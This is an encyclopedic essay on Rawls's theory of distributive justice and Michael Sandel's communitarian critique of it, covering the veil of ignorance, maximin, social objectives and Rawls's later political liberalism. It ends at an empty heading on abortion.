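# Communitarian and libertarian critiques of Rawls's theory of distributive justice

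## Rawls's theory and the idea of a social objective

Distributive justice concerns how a society should share the benefits and burdens of living together, such as income, wealth, rights, offices and opportunities. The best-known modern theory of it comes from the American philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) argued that fair principles are the ones people would choose for their society without knowing who they would be in it. Communitarian critics, most notably Michael Sandel, hold that membership in communities partly makes people who they are and bears on what justice is. Libertarian critics, most notably Robert Nozick, hold that strong individual rights, including property rights, limit what anyone may do, including the state. The dispute matters in practice because anyone who instructs a powerful planner, human or artificial, has to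 decide what that planner should aim at on a society's behalf.

Rawls argued against utilitarianism, the view that the right institutions are those that produce the most satisfaction, in total or on average. He thought it a weak foundation for the basic rights of citizens, because if only satisfaction counts, a large enough gain for some people can in principle make up for a loss of liberty for others.

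### Choosing behind a veil

Rawls took the idea of a social contract from Locke, Rousseau and Kant, but changed what the parties agree to. They agree on the principles by which they will judge their institutions from then on, rather than agreeing to enter a society or set up a government. The original position is the imagined situation in which free and equal people make this agreement. Each tries to do as well as possible by their own aims, and none is moved by affection or envy towards the others.

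The parties in Rawls's original position choose principles of justice behind a veil of ignorance. They do not know their class, talents, strength, intelligence or idea of a good life, or even whether they are cautious or bold by temperament. They also do not know how rich their society is or which generation they belong to. They do know general facts about economics, psychology and how institutions work, since principles chosen without this knowledge might prove unworkable.

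The veil of ignorance is meant to stop people from tailoring principles to their own case. Edmonds (2025) observes in *Thought experiment 7* that investment bankers and social workers tend to disagree about the fair rate of tax, and Rawls put much disagreement of that sort down to bias. Locke's contractors, by contrast, know their sex, race and property, so most of them could rationally sign away their equal political rights to a small class of propertied men in return for the benefits of government (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Original Position*). Behind the veil, nobody knows which side of that bargain they would be on, and nobody has anything to bargain with. Everyone has the same information and reasons in the same way, so Rawls says that we can treat the agreement as the choice of one person picked at random.

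The original position is hypothetical, and some critics object that a contract nobody signed cannot bind anybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard reply that the original position creates no new obligations but is used to work out what people's existing convictions about fairness commit them to. The argument then depends on how the choosers are described. If the description leaves out something that matters to justice, or includes something that does not, the resulting principles will be flawed too.

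The parties do not know what they want, so Rawls has them choose on the basis of primary goods: rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the bases of self-respect. He first presented these as things a rational person wants whatever else that person wants. In the revised edition he ties them to a moral ideal and describes them as what free and equal citizens need to cooperate over a whole life and to form, revise and pursue their own aims. The parties therefore try to secure as large a share of primary goods as they can, and learn their own aims only later.

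### The two principles and their order

Rawls argues that the parties would settle on two principles. The first gives each person an equal right to the most extensive system of basic liberties that everyone else can also have. His list of these liberties includes the right to vote and hold office, freedom of speech and assembly, freedom of conscience and thought, freedom from assault and arbitrary arrest, and the right to hold personal property. It does not include ownership of the means of production or freedom of contract as defenders of laissez-faire understand it.

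The other principle governs social and economic inequalities. Offices and positions must be open to all under fair equality of opportunity, so that people with similar gifts and motivation have similar prospects in every part of society. The inequalities that remain must work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged, a requirement called the difference principle. Suppose that people who start life in the entrepreneurial class can expect much more than those who start as unskilled labourers. On Rawls's view, the gap is just only if narrowing it would make the labourers even worse off, perhaps because the prospect of high rewards leads entrepreneurs to innovate, which raises everyone's wages. He leaves it to others to determine whether this is true of any actual economy.

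Rawls ranks these requirements lexically, as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when their first letters match. Equal liberty comes first, fair opportunity second, and the difference principle applies only among arrangements that satisfy both. A rise in the incomes of the poor therefore cannot justify taking away their votes. Rawls allows exceptions only where a society cannot yet make the basic liberties effective, and then only to help it reach the point where it can.

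### Why the parties would not gamble on the average

Rawls reasons that the parties begin from equal shares, because nobody behind the veil has grounds to demand more or reason to accept less. But some inequalities might leave everyone with more than equal division would, and people free of envy have no reason to refuse them. Since equality is the starting point, those who gain least from a proposed inequality have something like a veto over it.

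This does not yet show why the parties would refuse a bet. Edmonds raises the objection that people indifferent to risk might prefer the society with the highest average well-being and take their chances on their place in it. The economists William Vickrey and John Harsanyi had developed this idea before Rawls, and Rawls sets it out himself. Suppose a society has *n* members with levels of well-being *u*₁, *u*₂, …, *u*ₙ, and a chooser is equally likely to be any of them. The chooser's expected well-being is then (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ)/*n*, which is the average, so anyone who maximises expected well-being will choose the society with the highest average.

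Rawls first objects to the equal chances, which nothing the parties know supports. They come from the principle of insufficient reason, a rule for treating possibilities as equally likely when there is no evidence either way, and he thinks it would be irresponsible for the parties to stake their own and their descendants' lives on such numbers. He also doubts that the average means anything to the person choosing. Each *u* in the sum measures a life by the aims of the person who lives it, so the chooser adds up lives measured on many different scales, as if the chooser had no aims. Rawls's parties do not know what their aims are, but they know that they have some and will want to protect them.

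Rawls suggests the maximin rule, rather than the average, as a guide to the parties' reasoning. The rule picks the option whose worst outcome is best. One of his illustrations has three options. Two might bring $1,200 or $1,400 but might also lose $700 or $800. The third pays between $500 and $800, and maximin selects it. Rawls grants that this is a poor rule for most decisions, but says it makes sense when three conditions hold together: the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and could face outcomes that nobody could accept under the other options. He thinks the original position meets all three to a high degree.

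Rawls also gives arguments that do not depend on risk. The agreement is final, so the parties must be sure they could keep it even if they turned out to be the worst off. Rawls doubts that anyone could promise in good faith to accept worse lifelong prospects so that people who already have more can gain still more. He calls this difficulty the strains of commitment. He adds that people at the bottom of a society find it easier to respect themselves when its public rules allow the better off to gain only in ways that also help those at the bottom.

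Nobody could accept the loss of basic liberty, and this counts against utilitarianism as the sole principle of justice. It counts much less against a mixed view that guarantees the liberties and fair opportunity first and only then maximises average utility, so it gives less support to the difference principle in particular. Rawls separates these two comparisons in the preface to the revised edition. He still prefers the difference principle to the mixed view, but concedes that the case for it "is less evident" and is unlikely ever to be as strong as the case for the liberties.

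### Institutions, procedures and shares

The principles apply to the basic structure, a society's main institutions taken together: the constitution, the legal protection of liberties, markets, the property system and the family. Rawls starts there because these institutions shape people's prospects from birth, before they have done anything to deserve a better or worse start. Clubs, firms and private bargains may need other principles. His defenders later rely on this restriction when they answer Nozick. Even the "least advantaged" are a representative group, those least favoured by family origin, natural endowment and luck, rather than particular people.

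Rawls pairs this focus on institutions with a view about what makes shares just. In some cases we know the right result in advance and have a procedure that guarantees it. For example, if the person who cuts a cake must take the last slice, they will cut it evenly. A criminal trial also has a right result, the conviction of the guilty and nobody else, but no set of rules can guarantee it. In gambling, the only standard for a fair result is the procedure itself. If people freely place fair bets and nobody cheats, whatever distribution of cash they end up with is fair. Rawls calls this pure procedural justice, and he wants the economy to work this way. Once the basic structure satisfies the two principles and people act within its rules, the resulting shares are just, whatever they turn out to be. But the procedure must actually be carried out. A distribution is not fair merely because it could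 have resulted from a series of fair bets, since almost any distribution could have.

Rawls contrasts this with allocative justice, the division of a given stock of goods among known people with known desires who did nothing to produce it. He considers the abstract question of which division of such a stock is better and concludes that "there is simply no answer to this question". Utilitarians can answer it because they judge every distribution by the satisfaction it yields, and they regard institutions as more or less imperfect means of producing the most satisfaction.

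### Three social objectives

A social objective is a rule that ranks whole states of society, so that a planner or a machine can pick the highest. Write *x* for a possible state of society and *u*ᵢ(*x*) for how well off person *i* is in it. Three simple objectives are then:

- **Sum of utilities:** choose *x* to maximise *u*₁(*x*) + *u*₂(*x*) + … + *u*ₙ(*x*).
- **Equality:** choose *x* to minimise the gap maxᵢ *u*ᵢ(*x*) − minᵢ *u*ᵢ(*x*).
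- **Maximin:** choose *x* to maximise minᵢ *u*ᵢ(*x*), the smallest of the *u*ᵢ(*x*).

When the population is fixed, the sum and the average give the same ranking. Take three societies of three people each.

| Society | Well-being of its members | Sum | Gap | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 10 | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 30, 14, 12 | 56 | 18 | 12 |
| C | 60, 20, 5 | 85 | 55 | 5 |

A ranks first by equality, B by maximin and C by the sum. Even the worst-off person in B has more than anyone has in A, so a planner who chooses A over B makes everyone poorer to close the gap. Moving from B to C raises the total by 29 points but takes 7 from the person who had least in B.

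If the same figures are incomes and the chooser has an equal chance of each place, the choice behind the veil can depend heavily on attitudes to risk. Someone who cares only about expected income chooses C. A moderately cautious person, who values every doubling of income equally, also chooses C, because the incomes multiplied together come to 1,000 in A, 5,040 in B and 6,000 in C. A more cautious person, who wants the lowest average of 1/income, chooses B, because the averages are about 0.100 in A, 0.063 in B and 0.089 in C. Rawls accepts that enough risk aversion brings the average principle close to his own, but denies that his argument assumes extreme risk aversion. His argument therefore relies heavily on his doubts about the probabilities and on the strains of commitment. Experiments can test what people actually choose behind an artificial veil.

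Maximin also has an awkward implication. It ranks a society with well-being of 1,000, 900 and 11.9 below B, because the worst-off member has a tenth of a point less than B's. Rawls considers a similar case, in which allowing the rich to gain a billion dollars depends on whether the poor gain or lose a penny. He answers that such a case cannot arise, because with equal liberties, open positions and competitive markets, large gains at the top come with real gains at the bottom. This answer depends on how institutions work, so a planner who applies the formula alone to an arbitrary list of options cannot rely on it.

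Maximin on utilities is a simplification of Rawls. He measures primary goods instead of utility, which economists were slow to recognize, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*. He also puts liberties first, so if B reached its figures by denying one of its members the vote, Rawls would rule it out before comparing the numbers. And he ranks sets of institutions by the prospects they offer to representative groups, so the rows of the table come nearest to his view when each number stands for what people in one social position can expect over a lifetime. Rawls avoided the name "maximin" for the difference principle, partly because it suggests that everything depends on fear of risk.

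Communitarians dispute Rawls's account of the chooser because they deny that people can set aside their own aims and loyalties when choosing principles of justice. Libertarians object to ranking distributions by how much each person gets. They hold that people have rights to what they own before any society sets out to distribute it, and that no one can tell from the size of people's holdings whether they hold them justly.

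## Sandel's objection to the self behind the veil

Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, directs his best-known criticism of Rawls at the person who chooses in the original position. He set it out in *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1982) and restated it in a 1984 article, *The Procedural Republic and the Unencumbered Self*. Honneth (1995), in *The Limits of Liberalism*, credits this objection with opening, at least to some extent, the debate between liberals and communitarians. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, others, usually critics, applied the communitarian label to Sandel and to the philosophers Alasdair MacIntyre, Charles Taylor and Michael Walzer.

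According to Sandel, Rawls's argument holds only if people are unencumbered selves, complete before and apart from any aims or ties. His definition, which David Gordon quotes in *The Trouble with Sandelism* (Mises Review, 2005), always distinguishes between "the values I have and the person I am". On this view, someone who deeply loves a brother or a church has that love as a possession and would be the same person without it. Sandel takes Rawls to hold that people must regard themselves as distinct from their aims, however strongly they feel about them and however hard it would be to give them up.

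### From neutral principles to a chooser without ties

Sandel's reasoning fits into four premises and a conclusion:

1. Principles of right must not rest on any view of the good life.
2. So the person who chooses them must be identifiable apart from any aims or ties.
3. A person of that kind can have ties only by choosing them.
4. But some ties partly make us who we are, and we did not choose them.
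5. So the chooser is not one of us, and its principles lack the authority Rawls claims for them.

Liberals themselves demand neutrality. Sandel (1997) explains in *The Constitution of the Procedural Republic* that neutrality is appealing because citizens of a modern society disagree about morality and religion. A state that built one view into its basic law would impose it on citizens who do not share it, so it seems reasonable to set those disagreements aside when designing a system of rights.

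However, Rawls's principles do rest on some views about what is good, and Gutmann (1985) lists several in *Communitarian Critics of Liberalism*. Rawls assumes that people share an interest in things like income and self-respect, that they do not all share a religion or a form of family life, and that they want to decide for themselves how to live, or at least do not want the authorities to decide for them. People who valued none of this would have no reason to accept the veil. Rawls also says that we should revise the description of the original position if it yields principles that clash with our firmest convictions. He therefore needs only the weaker premise that principles of right must not depend on one of the particular ideals that citizens dispute. It is much less clear that this premise requires a self without aims.

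Sandel cites Rawls to support the inference from neutrality to a detached chooser. Rawls writes that the self is prior to its ends. He also writes that our particular conception of the good is morally irrelevant, because we acquire it through the same sorts of accident that lead us to disregard our sex and class. Sandel concludes that Rawls treats people's deepest convictions as part of their circumstances, like their place of birth, rather than as part of who they are.

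Gordon, a libertarian who shares neither philosopher's politics, thinks Sandel has misread Rawls's remark about priority. In that passage Rawls denies that people have one dominant end, such as happiness, against which they measure all the others. He says nothing there about how tightly they hold their ends. Gordon makes the same point about the veil. People with different ideas of a good life would still face the question of how to share the benefits of cooperation, even if none of them could give up any of their convictions.

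On this reading, the veil limits the reasons that may count in an argument about basic institutions and leaves open what people are like. It works like the rule that a judge whose son comes before the court has to hand the case to a colleague. That rule keeps one kind of reason out of one kind of decision, and it does not imply that judges have no children or that a good judge could stop being a parent.

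Rawls's argument for religious liberty fits this reading better than Sandel's. The parties insist on freedom of conscience because each might have religious or moral obligations that nobody could responsibly put at risk. People who could drop any conviction at will would need this guarantee much less.

Sandel can still ask why these reasons, and not others, should be excluded. The answer is obvious for the judge, who owes the defendant an impartial hearing. Rawls answers that citizens are free and equal persons, able to form and revise their aims, and that fair institutions should respect this ability. This is a moral ideal, and someone who thinks keeping faith with an inherited duty matters more than being able to revise it may reject the ideal without being mistaken about how minds work. So Rawls does not need to describe people as unencumbered selves, but he does give great weight to their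 capacity to form and revise their aims. In later work he claimed to need no theory of the self at all.

### Choosing ends and discovering them

If people were complete before they had any ties, every tie would be something they had chosen to add. Sandel thinks this would make choice itself shallow. Choosers with no prior commitments could do little more than identify their strongest desire and look for the best way to satisfy it. In his view, people who deliberate seriously also ask who they are. A son deciding whether to take a job abroad while his mother is ill asks what somebody with his history should do, as well as which of his wishes is stronger, and the answer may make some of those wishes seem trivial.

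Sandel describes friendship as a way of knowing someone as well as liking them, so a friend may offer a truer account of a person than the person had before. As Sandel reads Rawls's view of benevolence, friends can only promote a good that the other person has already identified alone.

Kymlicka (1988), in *Liberalism and Communitarianism*, answers that liberals need not value choice in the way this criticism assumes. A life does not improve with every extra choice. Someone who marries twenty times is not doing better than someone who never had reason to reconsider a first marriage, and commitments would not be commitments if people questioned them every day. Kymlicka adds that people rarely act for the sake of freedom. An author writes a book because something is worth saying, and freedom matters because it lets the author say it. A liberal can therefore agree with Sandel that people judge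 which ends are worth pursuing rather than simply picking them.

Sandel's idea that people discover their ends rather than choose them has its own difficulties. Gutmann gives the example of Geraldine Ferraro, the Democratic candidate for US vice-president in 1984, a woman from a Catholic, working-class Italian family. Ferraro would have found "Who am I?" no easier to answer than "Which ends should I choose?", because no single way of life follows from all of those facts together. People also often take on a role because they already value what goes with it, as when someone becomes a nurse to care for the sick. Even people who discover their ties by looking back at their history must still decide which ones to act on.

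### Three kinds of community

Sandel uses the contrast between choosing and discovering to distinguish three ideas of community. Imagine a fishing village whose residents maintain a harbour together.

In an instrumental community, each household pays its share because its own boats need the harbour. The households regard the arrangement as a burden, and any that could get the same benefit for less would leave.

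In a sentimental community, members care about each other's welfare and value their shared work for its own sake. Sandel places Rawls's view in this category because Rawls hopes that citizens will come to value their just institutions as good in themselves. But these citizens' identities were already settled before they joined the community and grew attached to it.

In a constitutive community, the residents understand themselves as people of that harbour. They did not join it as one joins a club. Membership is part of what they are, as well as something they have and enjoy, so someone who left might no longer be sure who they were. Sandel argues that Rawls has no room for this third kind of community, because unencumbered selves could form any association they liked but could never belong to one that put their identity at stake.

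This argument again depends on whether Rawls needs such selves. If the veil only limits the reasons people may use when arguing about institutions, the villagers can live in a constitutive community and still ask, behind the veil, what any village and its neighbours owe each other. Rawls's principles would then affect their community from outside, for instance by requiring that people be free to leave it.

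### Family, country and faith

Sandel is most persuasive about families. A woman who looks after her ageing father did not choose to be his daughter, and it would be odd to explain her duty by saying that she once agreed to it, so not all special obligations come from consent. But Rawls does not ask her to forget her father when she decides how to spend her weekends. If she also ran a public housing office, the same bond would not excuse moving him to the top of the waiting list. If he had abandoned her when she was small, she would still be his daughter, but she might reasonably conclude that she owed him very little. Even when an attachment is constitutive, meaning that it is part of who someone is, we still have to judge how strong an obligation it creates and which decisions it should affect.

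Citizenship is one of Sandel's own examples. He thinks people who see themselves as citizens of a particular republic, or as heirs of a particular revolution, may owe some others more than justice requires "or even permits". In a story Gordon tells, someone asked Enoch Powell, a British nationalist politician, which nationality he would have wanted had he not been born British, and he instantly replied "British". The question assumed that Powell could set his nationality aside and choose another, and his answer rejected that assumption. His reply illustrates how central an attachment can be to a person's sense of self, but it gives no reason to think that such a person cannot ask whether British law treats others fairly.

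Gutmann worries about what happens when a community's sense of itself guides the law. Sandel wrote that communitarians would be more willing than liberals to let a town ban pornographic bookshops for offending its way of life. He saw little danger in this because he thought intolerance grows mainly where people have lost their roots. Gutmann answers with seventeenth-century Salem, where settled Puritans hunted witches for the sake of the common good. In her view, minorities owe their safety to enforceable rights, not to settled traditions alone. Salem is a single case, but it shows that settled roots do not guarantee tolerance. Gutmann grants that Sandel may still be right that uprooted societies have produced more intolerance, in the form of fascism.

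Religious duties create the most trouble for Rawls. People who rest on the Sabbath because God commands it do not regard this as a preference about how to spend a day. Rawls can accept that, and the parties behind his veil protect freedom of conscience because they may turn out to have such duties. But if believers think God commands the whole community to rest, the veil excludes the reason they consider decisive. Rawls would reply that nobody behind the veil knows whether they will keep the Sabbath, another holy day or none, so nobody would risk letting the majority impose its day on everyone. Believers can follow this reasoning and still object that it gives no weight to a divine command. Their objection does not depend on believing that Rawls thinks of them as detached from their faith.

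### Whether "partly" gives the argument away

Sandel writes that people's attachments only "partly define the person I am". In his view, the outline of an identity is in some ways open to revision, and people can gain some distance from their history by reflecting on it, though that distance is never secure.

Kymlicka's main reply builds on this. He argues that liberals do not need a self that exists without any ends. They need only the claim that no end is exempt from re-examination. There are two claims here that are easy to confuse:

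- For every tie, there is some standpoint from which the person can question it.
- There is some standpoint from which the person can question every tie at once.

Liberal freedom requires only that people be able to question each of their attachments, which does not imply that they can step back from all of them at once. Sailors can replace every plank of a ship one at a time while standing on the others, although they could not remove all the planks together. Similarly, a woman may question her religion in light of her loyalty to her family, and at another time question that loyalty in light of her religion. Kymlicka describes ethical reasoning as comparing one life full of ties with another. If Sandel allows people to revise even the attachments that partly define them, then he and Rawls agree on the freedom that matters politically and differ mainly over how much of a person to count as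 the "self".

The veil does seem to require more than this, because it removes knowledge of all a person's particular ties at once. Kymlicka's reply therefore works best alongside the point about the judge. People can leave all their ties out of an argument's premises without living without them even for a moment. A devout Catholic can work out what someone who didn't know their own religion would agree to, and remain devout throughout.

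Sandel could strengthen his claim by dropping the word "partly", but a person made up wholly of a community's ends would have nothing left with which to judge the community. A writer in *Partisan Review* (1990) already objects that Sandel and MacIntyre give people no sound basis for rising above their social roles and criticising their society. Dagger (1999) makes a related complaint in *The Sandelian Republic and the Encumbered Self*, arguing that Sandel attacks the unencumbered self so hard that he threatens liberal principles on which he implicitly relies.

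Gutmann thinks that the dispute rests on a false choice. Sandel offers a choice between an identity independent of all ends and one that the community supplies, and between justice that always comes first and a common good that replaces it, but most people live somewhere in between. She also uses his account of identity against him, arguing that if people's deepest commitments make them who they are, a commitment to treating others as equals can be one of them. She says that respect for other people's freedom of religion is as basic to her own identity as being Jewish and celebrating Passover with family and friends. Matravers and Pike (2003), in *Debates in Contemporary Political Philosophy*, call this an embarrassment for communitarians, since citizens of a liberal democracy who take their identity partly from its values will find liberal justice among those values.

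Gutmann admits that Rawls cannot be neutral about every theory of the self. If the community's ends shaped some people so thoroughly that they could not appreciate the value of justice, they would have no reason to accept his principles. Rawls therefore has to deny that we are like that. This denial is modest, and Sandel is committed to it too, because he says that the community's ends only "partly" shape who we are.

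Sandel's strong conclusion, that the chooser is not one of us, therefore fails. The chooser can reason about fairness without appealing to their own position, as real people can, but lacks much else that real people have. The abstraction may still omit something that a theory of justice should count. In a footnote, Gutmann says that Sandel comes close to making a more limited and potentially more plausible argument, that Rawls may have started from the wrong facts about us by relying on what we share with all free and rational beings and ignoring our membership of particular communities. Sandel's example of factory closures shows what this could mean. He suggests that states might regulate closures to protect towns from sudden industrial change. A planner who counts only each person's income and opportunities could record the lost wages, and perhaps the cost of moving house, but not the loss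 of the town itself. Gutmann thinks that Rawls's principles permit such laws and may even require them, though she credits communitarians with making the survival of local communities an explicit concern.

### An agreement without a bargain

Sandel also argues that Rawls's principles can't get their authority from an agreement. A contract binds people because they consented to it, and Rawls presents his principles as the object of an agreement. But people bargain because they differ in what they want, what they know or what they can threaten to withhold. The veil removes these differences, which is why Rawls can treat the agreement as one person's choice.

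Sandel's objection rests on two meanings of the word "agree". A buyer and a seller agree *to* a price, which binds them because they settled on it. Two accountants agree *that* a column of figures comes to 412, but the total would be the same if they disagreed. Sandel thinks the parties in the original position resemble the accountants, and that what happens behind the veil is "not a contract or an agreement but if anything a kind of discovery". This is awkward for Rawls, who says that the parties construct principles of justice rather than find them in an existing moral order. Rawls also faults utilitarians for treating many separate people as one, yet his own procedure appears to end with a single mind.

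The charge about separate people is the easier one to answer. Whether a lone chooser merges people or keeps them separate depends on what the chooser has to justify. In the previous section's example of three societies, a chooser who maximises the sum picks C and lets large gains for one person outweigh what the worst off would lose. A chooser who must be able to defend the result to whoever does worst picks B, because other people's gains cannot outweigh that person's complaint.

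Rawls can also say that agreement adds something to solitary choice, since the strains of commitment rule out principles that a gambler might accept alone. But these strains are just another consideration for a single reasoner, and no one actually makes a promise to anyone else. So Sandel is right that consent does not give the principles their authority. If the original position is a way of working out what people's convictions about fairness imply, as its defenders say, it never needed consent. The principles then have as much authority as those convictions and the description of the choosers can give them.

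### When justice replaces affection

Rawls calls justice the first virtue of social institutions. Following David Hume, he also says that questions of justice arise only under certain conditions, chiefly moderate scarcity and limited concern for other people. Sandel infers that people who care enough for each other need justice less, and that more justice is not always an improvement.

Sandel's main example is a close family whose members are generous to each other and seldom think about their fair shares. Then they begin to quarrel, affection cools, and parents and children start to insist on their rights. From then on they all behave scrupulously, and each gets exactly what fairness demands. The family now has more justice, in the sense that its members appeal to it and act on it, but few people would say that it has recovered what it lost. Sandel concludes that the value of justice depends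 on what it replaces. It is a clear gain when it replaces exploitation but can be a loss when it replaces generosity. He compares it to courage in a war zone, which people badly need but would rather not need.

The example shows that there is more to a good life together than justice. Gutmann agrees, and imagines a society in which people respect each other's rights perfectly but form no friendships and join no associations. It might be just, but it would not be the best society we could hope for. She also accepts that love and benevolence could make justice unnecessary. But she denies that any of this undermines Rawls's theory. Rawls claimed that justice has priority in institutions, and his argument requires that priority only in societies where people disagree about the good life and care about their freedom to choose one.

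The family is also a risky model. Gutmann recalls that critics of liberalism in the 1960s often saw women's position in the family as a symptom of their oppression. A household can look generous because one member never complains. If a wife gives up her career and her savings and nobody mentions fairness, an observer cannot tell from the silence whether the family has no need of justice or is treating her unjustly. Her legal right to a share of the property does not harm a loving marriage in which she never has to use it, and it protects her if the love ends.

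Sandel does not expect affection to replace justice across a whole country, because he thinks citizens cannot know each other, or each other's ends, well enough to govern by the common good alone. He writes that this is unlikely to change altogether. But he objects to treating the distance between citizens as fixed. He thinks good politics might sometimes reduce it and allow them to "know a good in common that we cannot know alone".

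## Rawls's political reply and Sandel's answer

Three years after Sandel's book appeared, Rawls (1985) answered him by restating what his theory was meant to do, in *Justice as Fairness: Political not Metaphysical*. Rawls offered his principles only for the basic structure of modern constitutional democracies. He asked whether people who disagree about religion and philosophy could all willingly accept the principles as terms for living together, without having to accept them as true. He developed this reply in *Political Liberalism*, first published in 1993 and in an expanded edition in 2005.

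### Arguing under rules

Rawls calls the original position a device of representation because its features stand for convictions about what counts as a good reason. The veil, for instance, stands for the conviction that being rich is no reason to expect others to accept principles that favour the rich. Anyone can enter the original position at any time by arguing under its rules. Rawls thinks this no more commits people to a theory of the self than playing Monopoly commits them to thinking they are landlords.

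In a footnote, Rawls says that Sandel was mistaken to find a self stripped of its attributes in the original position. He doubts that any passage in *A Theory of Justice* requires that reading, but says the essential point is whether the theory needs such a self. He accepts that his argument may presuppose something about persons, but thinks any such presupposition is probably too general to favour Descartes's, Kant's or a materialist's view of the self over the others.

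This reply deals with the charge that the veil describes a strange kind of person, but it raises another problem. In a review of Rawls's *Political Liberalism*, Sandel (1994) argues that Rawls once had a reason for hiding the choosers' aims from them. In 1971, as Sandel reads him, Rawls held that the capacity to choose ends is more basic to human nature than the ends people choose. Without that claim, Rawls needs another reason why people should set aside their convictions when they think about justice.

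### What a citizen keeps

Rawls bases his reply on a political conception of the person, which describes people only as citizens. Citizens have the capacity to understand and act on fair terms of cooperation, and the capacity to form, revise and pursue an idea of a good life. They can also take responsibility for their aims, so a strong desire for expensive things does not entitle anyone to a larger share.

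In Rawls's view, citizens are free partly because their legal standing does not depend on what they currently believe. People who convert to another religion keep their property and basic rights, and lose only the claims that came with their old faith. Rawls gives the example of Saul of Tarsus, who became Paul the Apostle on the road to Damascus. Paul was in one sense a different man, but his public identity had not changed. Rawls accepts that some people find it unthinkable to see themselves apart from a faith or a loyalty, and might see no point in carrying on without it. He therefore allows for Sandel's constitutive attachments, but assigns them to a person's "nonpublic identity".

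Sandel replies that religious believers must still act as unencumbered selves in politics. Rawls gives citizens' claims weight because citizens make them, provided the claims are compatible with justice. In Sandel's view, this gives a divine command the same standing as anything else people want, and makes it hard to explain why religious duties deserve special respect.

A court case that Sandel discusses elsewhere helps to test this. In 1985 the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let Sabbath observers take their weekly day off on their Sabbath. One justice reasoned that every employee would value the right to choose their day off. Sandel thinks the ruling treats religion as a matter of choice, although observers do not choose which day is the Sabbath. The philosopher Michael Rosen replies, in *Liberalism, Republicanism and the Public Philosophy of American Democracy*, that an unbeliever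 may also feel obliged to spend Sundays with their family. Rosen tends to think the Court was right, but says a liberal could oppose the ruling by treating the Sabbath as an unchosen burden, like a disability, that the law should make allowance for. Neither argument assumes that people choose their religion, so Sandel's complaint counts against the Court's reasoning more than against Rawls's conception of the citizen.

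### Agreement for different reasons

Rawls expects disagreement about religion, philosophy and morality to last, because people who reason conscientiously under free institutions will reach incompatible conclusions, and only oppressive state power could make them agree. He calls this condition reasonable pluralism. As Sandel points out, Rawls admits that he overlooked it in *A Theory of Justice*, where he expected all the citizens of a just society to accept its principles on the basis of a single philosophical doctrine.

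Rawls now hopes for an overlapping consensus, in which citizens support the same political principles for different reasons. He imagines three groups. One belongs to a religion that teaches toleration, another follows the moral philosophy of Kant or John Stuart Mill, and a third thinks the political principles need no further support. A truce between these groups might end as soon as one became strong enough to rule the others. In an overlapping consensus, the strongest group would still have its own moral reasons for following the principles. Rawls calls his hopes for such a consensus "highly speculative".

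Citizens who share no religion or philosophy need some other way to justify laws to each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, the rules of a common life must be in some sense acceptable to everyone they are meant to bind. Rawls (1997), in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, applies this to judges, officials and candidates. When they debate fundamental questions, they should give reasons they think other free and equal citizens might reasonably accept. Michael Servetus could understand why John Calvin wanted to burn him at the stake, but nobody could expect Servetus, as a free and equal citizen, to accept Calvin's reasons. The duty to use public reason is moral rather than legal, and it does not apply to discussion in churches, universities or the media.

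### Slavery and shared traditions

Sandel answered Rawls in a new final chapter for the 1998 edition of *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice*. The chapter repeats a central claim of Sandel's 1994 review. He accepts that Rawls has freed his theory from disputes about the self, but thinks this has left it open to other objections. Rawls does not say that the religious and moral doctrines he sets aside are false. If one of them is true, what it demands might matter more than social peace or mutual respect. So whether it is reasonable to set aside a grave moral question depends partly on the right answer to it.

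Sandel draws his main example from the 1858 debates between Abraham Lincoln and Stephen Douglas. Douglas wanted the federal government to take no side on slavery and let each territory decide. He said he did not care whether slavery was "voted up or voted down". Lincoln answered that only someone who saw nothing wrong with slavery could say that. He was not an abolitionist, but he wanted to stop slavery from spreading, and he held to this even when it threatened civil war.

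The philosopher Thomas Nagel, reviewing Sandel's essays for The New York Review of Books in 2006, thinks the comparison with Douglas misunderstands liberalism. Rawls wants the state to be neutral only on questions that it can leave to private choice. Slavery was not such a question, because it was part of the law of property and the Constitution counted each slave as three fifths of a person when it allotted seats in Congress. Rawls also treats the injustice of slavery as a fixed point that any acceptable theory must respect, and his test for public reasons rules slavery out, so he does not need to side with Douglas.

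But Sandel also asks where Rawls gets the idea that everyone is free and equal. Rawls says he draws it from the public culture of a democracy. American culture supports the idea now, after the Civil War, several constitutional amendments and the civil rights movement. In 1858, however, the Constitution required the return of fugitive slaves, and the Supreme Court had recently ruled that black Americans were not citizens. Anyone who relied only on the culture of the time would have struggled to show that Lincoln was right. This objection survives Nagel's reply, because Rawls can condemn the slavery of 1858 only by giving human equality an authority that American institutions then denied it. He is entitled to do so, since he describes his political conception as a moral one, but he cannot rest the case on shared traditions alone.

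Richard Rorty, an American pragmatist philosopher, welcomed Rawls's turn to shared traditions. In a 1988 essay that Sandel quotes, Rorty reads the later Rawls as replacing a philosophical account of the self with a description of "the way we live now". Rorty thinks social policy needs no more authority than successful accommodation among people who have inherited the same traditions and face the same problems. If he is right, Sandel's original objection no longer matters, because a democracy does not need any theory of the self.

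Rorty's view does not help with the 1858 debate over slavery, however. White Americans had reached many accommodations over slavery, and the slaves had no part in them. Rawls does not go as far as Rorty. He begins with ideas that citizens share, but does not endorse them merely because they are shared. Democracies may well not need a theory of the self, but they still need moral grounds for judging their own traditions.

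The abolitionists are a further difficulty for Rawls, because many of them argued that slavery was a sin. His 1993 account of public reason seemed to bar citizens from using such arguments in election campaigns, or even voting on the basis of them. He made an exception for the abolitionists because they could have thought religious arguments were necessary to bring about a society in which public reason would be enough. Sandel finds it hard to believe that people who sincerely appealed to God's law thought this way. Rawls's 1997 version lets people bring religious arguments into political debate at any time, provided that they also offer public reasons in due course, which the abolitionists could easily have done. Sandel's charge that Rawls would impoverish public debate is much weaker against this version, though it still has some force on behalf of believers who have only a religious argument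 to give.

### Abortion

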